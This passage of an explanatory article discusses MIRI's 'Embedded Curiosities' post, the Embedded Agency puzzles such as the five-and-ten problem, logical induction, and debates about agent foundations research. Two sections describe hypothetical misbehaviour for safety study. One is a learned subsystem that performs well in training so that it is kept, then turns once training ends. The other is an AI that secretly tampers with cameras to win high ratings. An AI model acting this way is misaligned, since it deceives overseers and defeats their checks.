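# "Embedded Curiosities": curiosity, confusion and the case for agent foundations research

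## What is "Embedded Curiosities", and which puzzles does it refer to?

*Embedded Curiosities* is the short closing post of *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series about agents that are part of the world they act on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote the post as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of highly capable AI. It appeared on the online forum LessWrong on 8 November 2018, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. MIRI also published it on its blog.

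Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people think about what an agent is using the wrong basic concepts, because those concepts stop working once the agent is part of its surroundings. They argue that the developers of powerful AI will be in a bad position if they still have no better concepts, and they doubt that ordinary work on making AI more capable will clear up most of the confusion. They also warn against matching each puzzle in the series to a particular way a future AI might fail.

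The puzzles come from agent foundations, which is mostly mathematical and philosophical research into what agents are and how they reason. MIRI began this research to help make advanced AI safe. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, whether a person, a robot or a program. In a comment on the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, the lead of MIRI's agent foundations team described the series as a "refactoring" of that research, which presents mostly older problems as parts of one mystery.

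### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper version of the series, explains the mystery through two cartoon characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He is also clever enough to hold every game he might be playing in his head, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

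Alexei's situation illustrates what the series calls dualism, the modelling assumption that an agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The argument doesn't depend on whether minds are physical. Standard theories of rational choice rely on this assumption. The paper's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the environment's program, so simpler environments count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so no computer could run it, and it could not exist inside any of the computable environments it considers.

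Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI never faces, even approximately, several problems that an agent inside the world has to solve. They don't object that AIXI is impossible to run, because they agree with theorists who use such models to understand something that runnable systems share.

Emmy, who is playing real life, has those problems. She is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she acts on, smaller than that world, and made of the same kind of parts. No screen or controller separates her from the world. Textbook Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate description of her world, let alone a list of them. She can also change herself, and may do it badly. Her action is itself a fact about the world, so it is hard to say what it means for her to choose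 it over the others.

### Four gaps and four parts

In the closing post, Demski and Garrabrant write that they do not understand how Emmy "evaluates her options, models the world, models herself, or decomposes and solves problems". These gaps roughly correspond to the four main parts of the series.

Decision theory studies how to evaluate options. In the simplest account of a choice, a function f assigns a result to each action, and the agent picks the action for which f is highest. Alexei has such a function, but Emmy has only a world in which she will in fact do one thing. That world may contain copies or good predictors of her, whose behaviour seems to correlate with her decision. This raises the question of whether she should reason as if she were choosing for the copies too.

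The part on embedded world-models is about how an agent can represent something bigger than itself. It covers logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, and the trouble that arises when an agent finds that the terms in which it framed its goals do not fit the real world. It also covers self-reference, which is a problem because a map inside the territory can change the territory. The paper's example is a map of an unfinished road. The builders see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so no map of it can be accurate.

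"Models herself" points to robust delegation, but the match is loose because self-reference falls under world-models. In robust delegation, an agent builds a successor more intelligent than itself, or becomes one by modifying itself. The agent must be able to trust the successor in advance, and the successor must work out and respect the goals of a predecessor that is inconsistent and less intelligent.

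Decomposing problems leads to subsystem alignment, the task of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. An agent that builds houses may create a subsystem for the stairs, and it would be a mistake if that subsystem cared only about stairs. The problem is harder when nobody intended to create the subsystem. A broad enough search for solutions can find one that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the goal of the search. Demski and Garrabrant point to evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced organisms that want many other things.

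The headings were new in 2018, though they partly regrouped existing work. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the staff moved two earlier categories into embedded world-models and most of the work in three others into robust delegation, and added subsystem alignment as a new category. The paper emphasizes that the four are entangled aspects of one problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

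The decision theory part has the clearest case of a familiar concept failing for an embedded agent. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but it is hard to write down a general procedure that reliably leads to this choice when the agent can reason about its own program.

Versions of the difficulty had been around for some years. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing it, in connection with updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows whatever policy its earlier self would have committed to. Fallenstein later wrote up a formal treatment at a MIRI workshop, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013).

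In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent has the source code of two short programs, the universe and itself. The universe pays $10 if the agent takes the $10 and $5 if it takes the $5. A is the bill the agent takes, and U is the money it ends up with. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

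The sentence P, "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0", casts doubt on the expected outcome, in which the search finds nothing and the agent takes the $10.

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Then a long enough search turns up a proof in which x is greater than y, and the agent takes the $5.
2. In that case A = 5 and the universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Here "A = 10" is false, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true whatever the universe would have paid. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.
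4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent knows its own program and can go through the first three steps itself, which means that it can prove this conditional.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", the theorem reads □(□P → P) → □P.
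6. P therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The logic is valid. "If A = 10 then U = 10" is also true of this agent, and the two statements do not conflict, because A is never 10. The agent's mistake is to treat a vacuously true statement as a prediction. Searching longer does not help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof, and the statement it proves is true because the agent takes the $5.

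A reader's post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects to the first step because, even if a proof of P exists, the agent might find a proof favouring the $10 earlier and stop there. The objection is fair for an agent that acts on the first comparison it proves. The agent above avoids it by passing over comparisons that favour the $10 and continuing to search. But this means its program treats the two bills differently, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here. An agent that treats the bills alike and tries short proofs first does take the $10 in this universe, where the genuine proofs are very short. Demski and Garrabrant then put that agent in a universe that behaves identically but is harder to predict. The genuine proofs are longer there, but the spurious proof is hardly any longer, so the agent finds it first.

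Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, found that the argument works for an even-handed agent only if the agent knows that it will reach a proof of "if A = 10 then U = 0", if one exists, before any other proof about what the $10 yields. Vladimir Nesov had already proposed a patch, known as playing chicken with the universe. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. A sound proof system cannot contain such a proof, because the agent would immediately make its conclusion false. The agent therefore never learns in advance what it will not do, so it cannot use that knowledge to derive the vacuous conditionals. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, a trick of this kind is the only search strategy that guarantees the best choice.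 The trick is unattractive because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its program.

Using probabilities does not remove the problem. An action is usually evaluated by the probability of a good result given that action, P(result | action) = P(result and action) / P(action). If the agent knows it will not take the action, this is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, the fraction is defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other bad things would follow. Forcing the agent to act at random occasionally works better, because it learns from experience what each action leads to. But a random act can have different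 consequences from a settled habit. A security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, but an employer who judges character well would not hire a guard disposed to steal.

A commenter on *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* suggested using a weaker logic, such as a relevance logic, in which a falsehood does not imply everything. That would block the third step but leave open how to tell which statements about untaken actions an agent should believe.

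Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that a basic notion, the consequences of an action, is unclear even when everything about the world is known. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true as a logical conditional but false as a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if things went otherwise. The agent needs counterfactuals to choose well, but its proof search supplies only conditionals. Because the agent's program settles what it does, the other action is logically impossible for this agent, a case that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning don't cover. The correct answer looks easy from outside because whoever states the problem can treat the agent as separate from the universe and try different agents in its place. Emmy can't do this because she is part of the world she is reasoning about. People do manage to take the $10, so human decision-making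 must do something that these formal models lack. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future machines to fail because they work out their own actions in advance.

### Later versions and reception

The closing remarks also appear in later versions of the series. A full-text version, posted on LessWrong a week later, reproduces them under the heading "Concluding thoughts". The paper, as revised in 2020, keeps them with some changes. The post denies that the worry is about systems being "too Bayesian", and the paper replaces that phrase with "bad at counterfactuals" or "bad at world-modeling". The paper also compares agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, the page for the series on MIRI's site, lists the post as the afterword.

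The post drew little discussion. In GreaterWrong's archive it has 91 points and one comment, compared with 209 points and 17 comments for the full text. Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the part just before it, has 102 points and 12 comments. Readers who returned to the series for the forum's review of 2018 posts praised its clarity, and one wrote that it was the first thing to make MIRI's research understandable to them. Their praise is good evidence that the series explained its puzzles well, but almost no evidence about whether solving them would make AI safer. Most of the debate on that question is in exchanges about MIRI's research programme as a whole, some of them older than the series, and in the dozens of later posts and comments that link to the full text, the most recent from May 2026.

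## Why do the authors present the problems as puzzles when AI risk is their reason for working on them?

Demski and Garrabrant write in the closing post that most people who work on updateless decision theory or subsystem alignment do so because of AI risk. They share that motive and say that intellectual curiosity is not their ultimate reason for favouring these problems. They still present the problems as puzzles to avoid the long arguments about which conceptual insights AI developers will need, and because they think people misunderstand the work when they hear it described as a route to safety.

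They call the practical way of looking at research the "instrumental strategy" lens. Someone using it judges a question by the practical effect of answering it, in this case on AI risk. Someone using the curiosity lens looks for where their own understanding fails and works on that.

MIRI's earlier agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, took the instrumental approach of listing what would be valuable to understand in order to align AI, or get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Demski and Garrabrant explain that their problems overlap with that list because MIRI's researchers found both sets by asking which aspects of real-world optimization confused them most. Garrabrant later wrote that MIRI's papers had always been more about AI than the ideas behind them were. He thought this bias shrank once the research had stable funding and carried less of the burden of solving the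 whole alignment problem. He believed that *Embedded Agency* had not mentioned AI at all before a colleague helped edit it.

The puzzle framing therefore seems to be a fairly honest account of how the researchers chose their problems. But a problem can be confusing without being important for safety, so a separate argument is needed to show that these problems matter for safety.

### Two misreadings

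Demski and Garrabrant reject the idea that future AI systems will be "too Bayesian" and cause harm for that reason. A reader who has AI risk in mind may draw this conclusion because they will want to connect each problem to some way an AI could go wrong, and textbook Bayesian reasoning does not fit Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant reject even more firmly the idea that programmers will write future AI systems in second-order logic, a formal language that can make statements about all properties of numbers, for example, as well as about all numbers. A reader might get that idea from the five-and-ten problem, where the agent decides by searching for proofs. If the research were about repairing that agent, it would have little to do with neural networks.

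In a forum debate about whether developers can find dangerous flaws by testing, a participant asked why embedded agency problems would make an AI less safe and not just dysfunctional. Someone else replied by quoting the closing post's denial of a direct connection. That corrects a misunderstanding of the research, but it doesn't answer the question. Demski and Garrabrant's answer rests on their claim that today's basic concepts of agency are wrong.

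In *Comment on decision theory*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger rejects a similar reading. He writes that MIRI studies decision theory because counterfactuals and related problems are gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, not because it wants advanced AI to be "decision-theoretic".

Bensinger also quotes Soares, who describes the whole AI problem with a function f: Q → R. The function takes the AI's next action, encoded as a rational number, and returns a real number for how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. The AI has to find an input that makes the output large. Soares wants a theory of logical uncertainty for the search, and a decision theory to pick the right version of f, because the definition of f depends on what would happen if the AI took a given action. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent reasons wrongly about exactly that. So the puzzle concerns any AI that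 chooses actions, although it isn't a prediction of a particular accident.

Demski and Garrabrant deny a direct connection between the problems and AI risk only "in most cases", and subsystem alignment contains an exception. A search for a good program may find one that has goals of its own. That program may work out that it is in training and perform well only so that the developers keep it, while it watches for signs that training is over. Alignment researchers use the term "treacherous turn" for the change in its behaviour once it concludes that training has ended.

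Demski and Garrabrant use a toy problem, which is almost the same as the accident they fear, to show how little testing helps against this. A program must print only 1s, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Nobody can understand its code, so the only check is to watch it run. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before they print a 0. As programs get longer, the longest such delay grows faster than any computable function, so in the worst case no feasible amount of watching is enough.

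### Curiosity as a corrective

In the closing post, Demski and Garrabrant also say they think that people who follow their curiosity are drawn to their blind spots and re-check their assumptions. They argue that people who think only about practical impact feel more of an urge to rely on shaky premises, because they want something solid to build on early. They offer no evidence or examples for this.

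The claim is plausible, though. To argue that a project will reduce AI risk, a researcher needs some picture of how advanced AI will work, and in 2018 nobody had a reliable one. Researchers must have been tempted to settle on a picture and stop questioning it. But curious people have biases too. They may prefer problems that are elegant or suit their training, and they can stay with a puzzle long after they have stopped learning from it. Demski and Garrabrant recommend curiosity only "at times", to balance the practical view, and this modest claim is easier to accept.

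In 2025 researchers had much the same dispute about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team grants in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that curiosity-driven work can be very effective, but warns that it can end up in rabbit holes. The team advises researchers to start in a setting likely to be useful, set a time limit on exploration, and then check their findings on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

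A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that might work within ten years. David Bau (2025) also used history to respond to the pragmatic proposal in *In Defense of Curiosity*, where he compared the state of interpretability to that of glassmaking in seventeenth-century Murano.

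Newton and Darwin are good evidence that research can pay off without a plan for impact, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often it does, because curious people who found nothing didn't become famous. The warning about rabbit holes has a similar weakness, since it rests on the team's experience rather than a count of successful and failed projects.

### Working forward and working backward

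Demski and Garrabrant praise alignment research with more direct applications, but in the version on MIRI's blog they say it has a "different type signature" from their puzzles. In programming, a function's type signature specifies the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. The phrase suggests that the two kinds of research start from different things and produce different things.

Garrabrant explained this in a comment under *Embedded Agents*, replying to a reader who had asked what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency represents and what the other major parts are. He answered that agent foundations relates to other alignment work roughly as science relates to engineering. Agent foundations relies more on forward chaining, working outward from what one already knows until the problem looks easier. Other alignment researchers rely more on backward chaining, starting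 from a goal or a proposed solution, looking for what is wrong with it and trying to fix that.

He conceded that this may sound the wrong way round, because agent foundations researchers reason about superintelligent agents while others think about existing machine learning systems. But research on a remote subject can still be forward chaining, since that depends on whether the researcher starts from a plan.

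Garrabrant did not give the reader a percentage because he did not want to feel that he was justifying his own research in a place where people might take his words for an official statement. He wrote that he is trying to figure out what the other major parts of the problem are. That is consistent with working forward, since someone who works that way cannot divide up a problem before understanding it, but it would not much help anyone deciding how to divide money between research programmes.

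To illustrate the difference, Garrabrant quoted a story by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had given Hubinger a puzzle about robots in a maze. Each robot is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Robots that are close together can communicate. The task is to get a fixed number of them to traverse any maze. The main difficulty is that the robots, like Emmy, can't hold a full map, because the maze can be far too large for their memory.

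Hubinger worked backward from a proposed solution. He looked for a counterexample, repaired the solution and tried again, hoping to reach a solution that he could prove had no counterexample. He might, for example, have started with a robot that keeps one hand on the wall. This robot can fail in a maze with a free-standing block of walls in the middle, because it may circle the outer wall for ever and miss the passages around the block. He could repair this by leaving a second robot at the starting point, so that the first one can tell when it has returned there and try something else.

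Garrabrant proved everything he could about the robots until he had proved that he had a solution. He might have begun with a single robot in a long, featureless corridor. If it has k states, then after at most k steps it must be in a state it has been in before, and from then on it repeats itself. It therefore cannot count the steps in a corridor much longer than k. With two robots, one can stand still while the other walks away, and the distance between them records a number that neither could store alone. Together, these facts suggest what extra robots are good for, though they don't provide a plan for getting through a maze. They would also remain true if the puzzle changed. Garrabrant similarly expects agent foundations to hold up better than other alignment work if the field changes a great deal.

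He added that the story does not quite convey his approach, though he knew of no better one. The story also leaves out that agent foundations has no agreed statement of what a solution would be, which makes it much harder to tell whether results are getting closer to one. The maze puzzle is stated precisely, so a person who works forward can recognise a solution on reaching it.

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* describes backward chaining in almost pure form. Christiano, a theoretical alignment researcher, alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. In one of his examples, an AI predicts what its cameras will show if it carries out a given plan. Humans rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans that they would rate highly. In the failure story, it finds a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras,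 so that the videos look wonderful whatever is actually happening. Christiano then considers AI assistants that help the humans judge, finds a story in which that fails too, and moves on to another algorithm. Each of his problems is directly connected to an AI failure, which Demski and Garrabrant say is not true of most of theirs.

Christiano does this with pen and paper, so his work is theoretical, as agent foundations is. It also counts somewhat against the claim that practical aims make people rely on shaky premises. One of his failure stories involved an AI that simulates the world at the level of atoms. He noticed that no computer can run such a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. This is a problem of embedded agency, and he ran into it by working backward from a safety goal. He caught the bad premise, though he concluded that the basic danger survives in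 a more complicated version of the story. Demski and Garrabrant give no example of practical aims leading someone to rely on a shaky premise.

### The 2023 discussion

The question of motive came up again in 2023, when Nora Ammann, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel discussed the future of agent foundations in writing. They agreed to focus on how to strengthen the field and leave aside whether the research is valuable, but the two questions were hard to separate once they turned to recruiting experienced academics.

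Ammann warned that she had seen people become too focused on "the puzzles of agency" without a way to link them to AI risk. She argued that some ways of studying agency are more relevant to alignment than others, so researchers need a clear signal from the alignment problem to guide them. MacDermott agreed, and suggested explaining the basic problems of alignment to newcomers and letting them decide whether studying agency was a good way to attack those problems. Gietelink Oldenziel wanted recruits who really care about alignment, because he had seen people use the word as a label for whatever they already liked to work on.

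A commenter called Aysja disagreed with Ammann, arguing that the field needs more people who puzzle over agency and citing Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday. Shannon is an awkward example because he developed information theory at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, where sending messages was a practical problem. Demski and Garrabrant would agree with Aysja that good research can start from confusion. But they recommend curiosity to people who already have a practical motive, and their closing post doesn't imply that the motive is unnecessary.

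Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, separated a researcher's reason for choosing a problem from the daily work on it. He compared this to climate science, which a person can enter out of worry about global warming and still spend the working day trying to understand the climate. Of these positions, Altair's is the closest to "Embedded Curiosities", in which AI risk is the reason for the research and curiosity is a way of doing it. His position is also compatible with Ammann's warning, because a researcher can be absorbed in a puzzle all day and still ask now and then whether it is the right puzzle.

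The commenter cousin_it valued the puzzles in themselves. That is a good reason to work on them, but Demski and Garrabrant say it is not their ultimate reason. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for named problems that are also tractable. *Embedded Agency* names its problems, including logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant argue that these problems are central to understanding agency, but they give much less reason to think that anyone can solve them.

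## How could being less confused about agency make AI safer?

Demski and Garrabrant's safety argument in the closing post is that today's concepts of agency fail for embedded agents, that developers who still use them to build powerful optimizers (systems that search for whatever best meets some goal) will be in a bad position, and that capabilities research probably won't correct most of these concepts along the way. Together, these claims are a reason to work on the concepts directly. The conclusion also requires that direct work can succeed before the powerful systems arrive, a claim they don't defend in the post.

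A model can leave things out and still be useful, so the case for agent foundations research depends on current concepts of agency failing too badly for small corrections to fix. The five-and-ten problem is some evidence that they do, because more thinking doesn't help the agent in it. Demski and Garrabrant add that many theoretical guarantees about Bayesian learning assume the true world is among the learner's hypotheses, so an agent smaller than its world loses them. In the closing post on MIRI's blog, they describe dualism as an approximation that breaks down more easily as AI systems get smarter. That seems right for a system clever enough to reason about its own hardware and the people who run it.

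The claim about developers holds only if safe design depends on good concepts. In a 2017 exchange with a critic, Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, compared the danger to a decision from the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text. The choice looked minor, but it still causes security holes. Soares expected that an advanced AI with a serious flaw would probably not work, or that its developers would see that it was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. He thought catastrophe was less likely.

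Demski and Garrabrant support the claim about capabilities research with an analogy to evolution, which produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of agency. The analogy shows that a search can produce intelligence without anyone understanding it. It doesn't show that AI researchers will stay ignorant, because unlike evolution they can study what they have made. The claim therefore also requires that researchers can succeed without resolving their confusion. Jessica Taylor, who wrote a summary of the disagreement between Paul Christiano and MIRI, described how this might happen. If researchers train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true, the network may do well while they remain confused about how one ought to reason about unproved mathematics.

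### Deconfusion

On 22 November 2018, two weeks after the closing post, MIRI published a long research update under Soares's name, though several MIRI staff wrote parts of it. Soares used "deconfusion" to mean making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that 8 equals 0. Georg Cantor and later mathematicians resolved the puzzle by defining two infinite collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Adding eight items to the front of an endless list doesn't change its size, because every old item can move down eight places. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, so the step that led to 8 equals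 0 isn't allowed. By twenty, Soares could think clearly about infinity without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because he had learned Cantor's concepts.

He makes a similar point about electricity and magnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many of the phenomena by following an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations that other people could use and build on.

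The history of electricity gives mixed support to the claim that developers need better concepts. Faraday built a simple electric motor decades before Maxwell's equations, so useful engineering was possible without the theory. But radio depended on the theory, which predicted radio waves before anyone had deliberately produced them. Soares expects safe AI to be more like radio. He argues that the more powerful an optimizer is, the more precisely its developers have to aim it, though he admits that he cannot explain "optimization" or "aiming" without risking nonsense.

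Soares gives an example of the confusion he means. Nobody worries that the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo will take over the world, partly because they reason about a board and not about the world. But it is hard to say what counts as reasoning about the real world. It can't require an accurate picture of reality, since ancient humans reasoned well without knowing that equations describe the universe. Soares asks why a hunter-gatherer's beliefs about a forest full of spirits count as a representation of reality when a chessboard does not. If some dangers begin only when an AI reasons about the real world, developers would like to know when that has happened, but they can't yet state the question properly.

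### Logical induction

MIRI's best mathematical example of deconfusion is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 and which deals with logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical consequence of what a reasoner already believes. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so an ideal reasoner must be certain whether a very distant digit is a 7. A real reasoner that can't compute the digit would sensibly give a probability of 1/10 that it is a 7. That answer breaks the rules of the standard theory, and for a long time nobody had a good general account of why it is sensible.

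Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a betting market. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, so a probability of 0.3 is a price of 30 cents. A slow process keeps proving theorems, which settles more and more of the bets. The reasoner meets their criterion if no trader whose strategy a computer can run reasonably fast can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if it can win without limit while never risking more than some fixed amount.

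Suppose the reasoner prices shares in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader who knows none of the digits can sell every share, collect 30 cents each time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. If the price were 5 cents, the trader could buy shares instead and make 5 cents on average. Prices have to settle near 10 cents to defeat both strategies, provided that no fast method predicts the digits better than chance. The sensible answer therefore follows from a general rule that isn't specific to pi.

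Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so its early probabilities can be poor. According to MIRI's update, machine learning researchers don't use logical induction and were never supposed to. A few years before the paper, nobody could write down any theory of how to give reasonable probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle. Soares valued the paper for changing that, not for any particular algorithm or theorem in it. He described the progress as a little less confusion, not a full answer.

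Logical induction is good evidence that mathematics can clear up a basic confusion about reasoning. But it is only a partial success, even as theory. An agent with good probabilities for mathematical statements still needs a way to evaluate actions it won't take, which was the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem. Logical induction also doesn't show how such an advance would reach the people who build AI.

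### A path from theory to practice

A reader who had followed this research for a decade once asked whether anyone had explained concretely how it would help. The reader knew the general case for deconfusion and Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with a civilisation that tries to reach the Moon before it has calculus or Newton's mechanics. Rob Bensinger replied with an example that he said he had just made up:

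1. Developers now leave much of an AI's design to gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors. This produces systems that nobody could have built directly and that are very hard to understand.
2. If developers understood optimization better, they might be able to leave less of the design to such a search.
3. A formal model of embedded agents could provide some of that understanding and help steer the field towards less opaque systems.
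4. Developers could then find out what a system is optimizing for and which topics it is thinking about, limit how much effort it puts into a problem, and give good reasons to expect that it will do only the work they want.

The last step is the most convincing, since a system that people can inspect is easier to check than one they can't. The step from understanding to a new way of building AI is much harder. A person can know why a search produces opaque programs and still have nothing to use in its place. In one of their new projects in 2018, MIRI's researchers were looking for a replacement, with foundations of optimization that would be transparent from the start and as widely applicable as gradient descent. They were not trying to match the efficiency of existing methods, and Soares said that their algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. Even if the project had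 succeeded, developers would have needed a reason to accept a slower method.

Bensinger also argues for studying embedded agents in particular. Current theories of reasoning fail in many places, and most of the failures appear when the reasoner is part of the world. He takes this as a hint that one good idea about embedded reasoning might resolve several of these failures at once.

### Four cases for the research

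Bensinger's example is one of several explanations of how the theory would help, and people who argue about MIRI's research have often had different explanations in mind. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four of them in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*. "Highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD, is an older name for MIRI's agent foundations agenda.

| Case | What the research has to produce | Who has argued for it |
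|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for AI safety | Wei Dai |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a precise theory | Yudkowsky, Bensinger, Demski, Soares |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one well-understood agent from the ground up | Demski, who argues that this is possible |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | John Wentworth |

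The last two cases, precise specification and prediction, differ in how many AI systems the theory must cover. For precise specification, people must be able to understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how at least one advanced system will act, and its builders can choose a design that suits the theory. Prediction requires the same understanding of every system, including one that somebody else has trained by methods nobody understands. Vanessa Kosoy, a theoretical alignment researcher, called this too ambitious because analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable. Wentworth expects the problem to be solvable. He compares the theory he wants with statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following every particle.

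In the closing post, Demski and Garrabrant make the deconfusion case. They ask for better concepts and don't promise a theory for building an agent. Rice and Manheim's version of this case includes the claim that alignment is hopeless without the research, but Demski and Garrabrant say only that confused developers would be in a bad position. Demski goes further in a separate comment that Rice and Manheim quote, where he writes that AI safety work seems "fairly hopeless" while people are still so confused about intelligence and agency.

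In Rice and Manheim's summary, the agenda deserves priority only if safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. "Embedded Curiosities" doesn't need that condition, since its authors also praise more direct alignment research. But for the same reason, a funder can't use it to decide which kind of research to pay for first.

### Can an imprecise theory help?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubts that clearer concepts of rationality would reach real AI systems. He argues that people build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on the answer without thinking about how the chip adds numbers. Other programmers can build on that result, and others on theirs, until they have something as complicated as a search engine. An imprecise theory doesn't support this many layers. Knowledge of evolution tells doctors that overusing antibiotics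 may make the drugs less effective, because bacteria evolve resistance, but this conclusion is only one step from the theory.

Rice and Manheim use Shah's idea to define a precise theory as one that can support at least two further levels of abstraction or inference. Shah believes, with what he calls weak confidence, that MIRI's theories need this precision but will never have it. The theories would first have to change how people do machine learning, and the changed machine learning would then have to produce safe advanced AI.

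Another participant in the debate replied that an inexact theory can support several levels of abstraction if people know how far it may be wrong. A computer can still work when some of its transistors fail, because its designers made the higher levels tolerate such failures. Shah agreed that known margins of error would help, but he would be surprised if a theory of embedded rationality had margins narrow enough to be useful. Manheim also stressed margins of error in a comment on *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), the forum post that became the paper. He wrote that the post's definition of precision was mistaken. In his view, every further level of abstraction loses some accuracy, and a good theory lets people measure how much.

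Demski accepted Shah's account of where they disagree. He expects that people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, which would require a precise theory, but this is a prediction more than an argument. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that MIRI's researchers could also reject Shah's claim about what imprecise theories can do, but then they would have to be content with an imprecise theory as their final product. The deconfusion case allows the final theory to be imprecise.

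Shah makes an exception to his objection that supports the closing post's argument a little. He thinks it was important to clear up the idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, because that confusion was directly about AI safety. He objects to work on subjects further from safety, which he thinks includes most of MIRI's research. Kosoy answered by naming closer connections. For example, human values are probably tied to people's place in the world, and an AI that learns from a user has to translate what the user knows into its own point of view, which may require counterfactuals. These connections make Shah's chain of inferences look shorter, though Kosoy only sketched them.

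Christiano's objection is that a precise theory may not exist. In Taylor's summary of his views, good reasoning may be as messy as biology, with a few large patterns and many details that no simple rule captures. The history of AI supports him to some extent, since systems that learn how to reason have often beaten systems whose designers tried to write down the rules. Taylor contrasts this with an intuition on MIRI's side that things that look messy often have simple principles nobody has found yet. Another participant argued that a theory of rationality should be more like fundamental physics than like the coastline of Africa, for which nobody expects a simple equation. Both sides rely mostly on analogies, and the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and not yet precise.

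If Christiano is right, he has refuted precise specification but not deconfusion, since clearer concepts can be useful without an exact theory. But a defender who gives up on precision for this reason faces Shah's objection. The closing post's argument therefore depends on imprecise understanding being useful to people who build AI. Its examples of infinity and electromagnetism do little to show this, because both ended in exact mathematics.

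### Practical cost

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, argued in 2017 that even a precise theory might not help. His main evidence was AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the prediction method it relies on. Dewey had found no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of this kind to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. He also thought that following the theory might take too much computation, and that approximations needing less might lose the properties that made it attractive.

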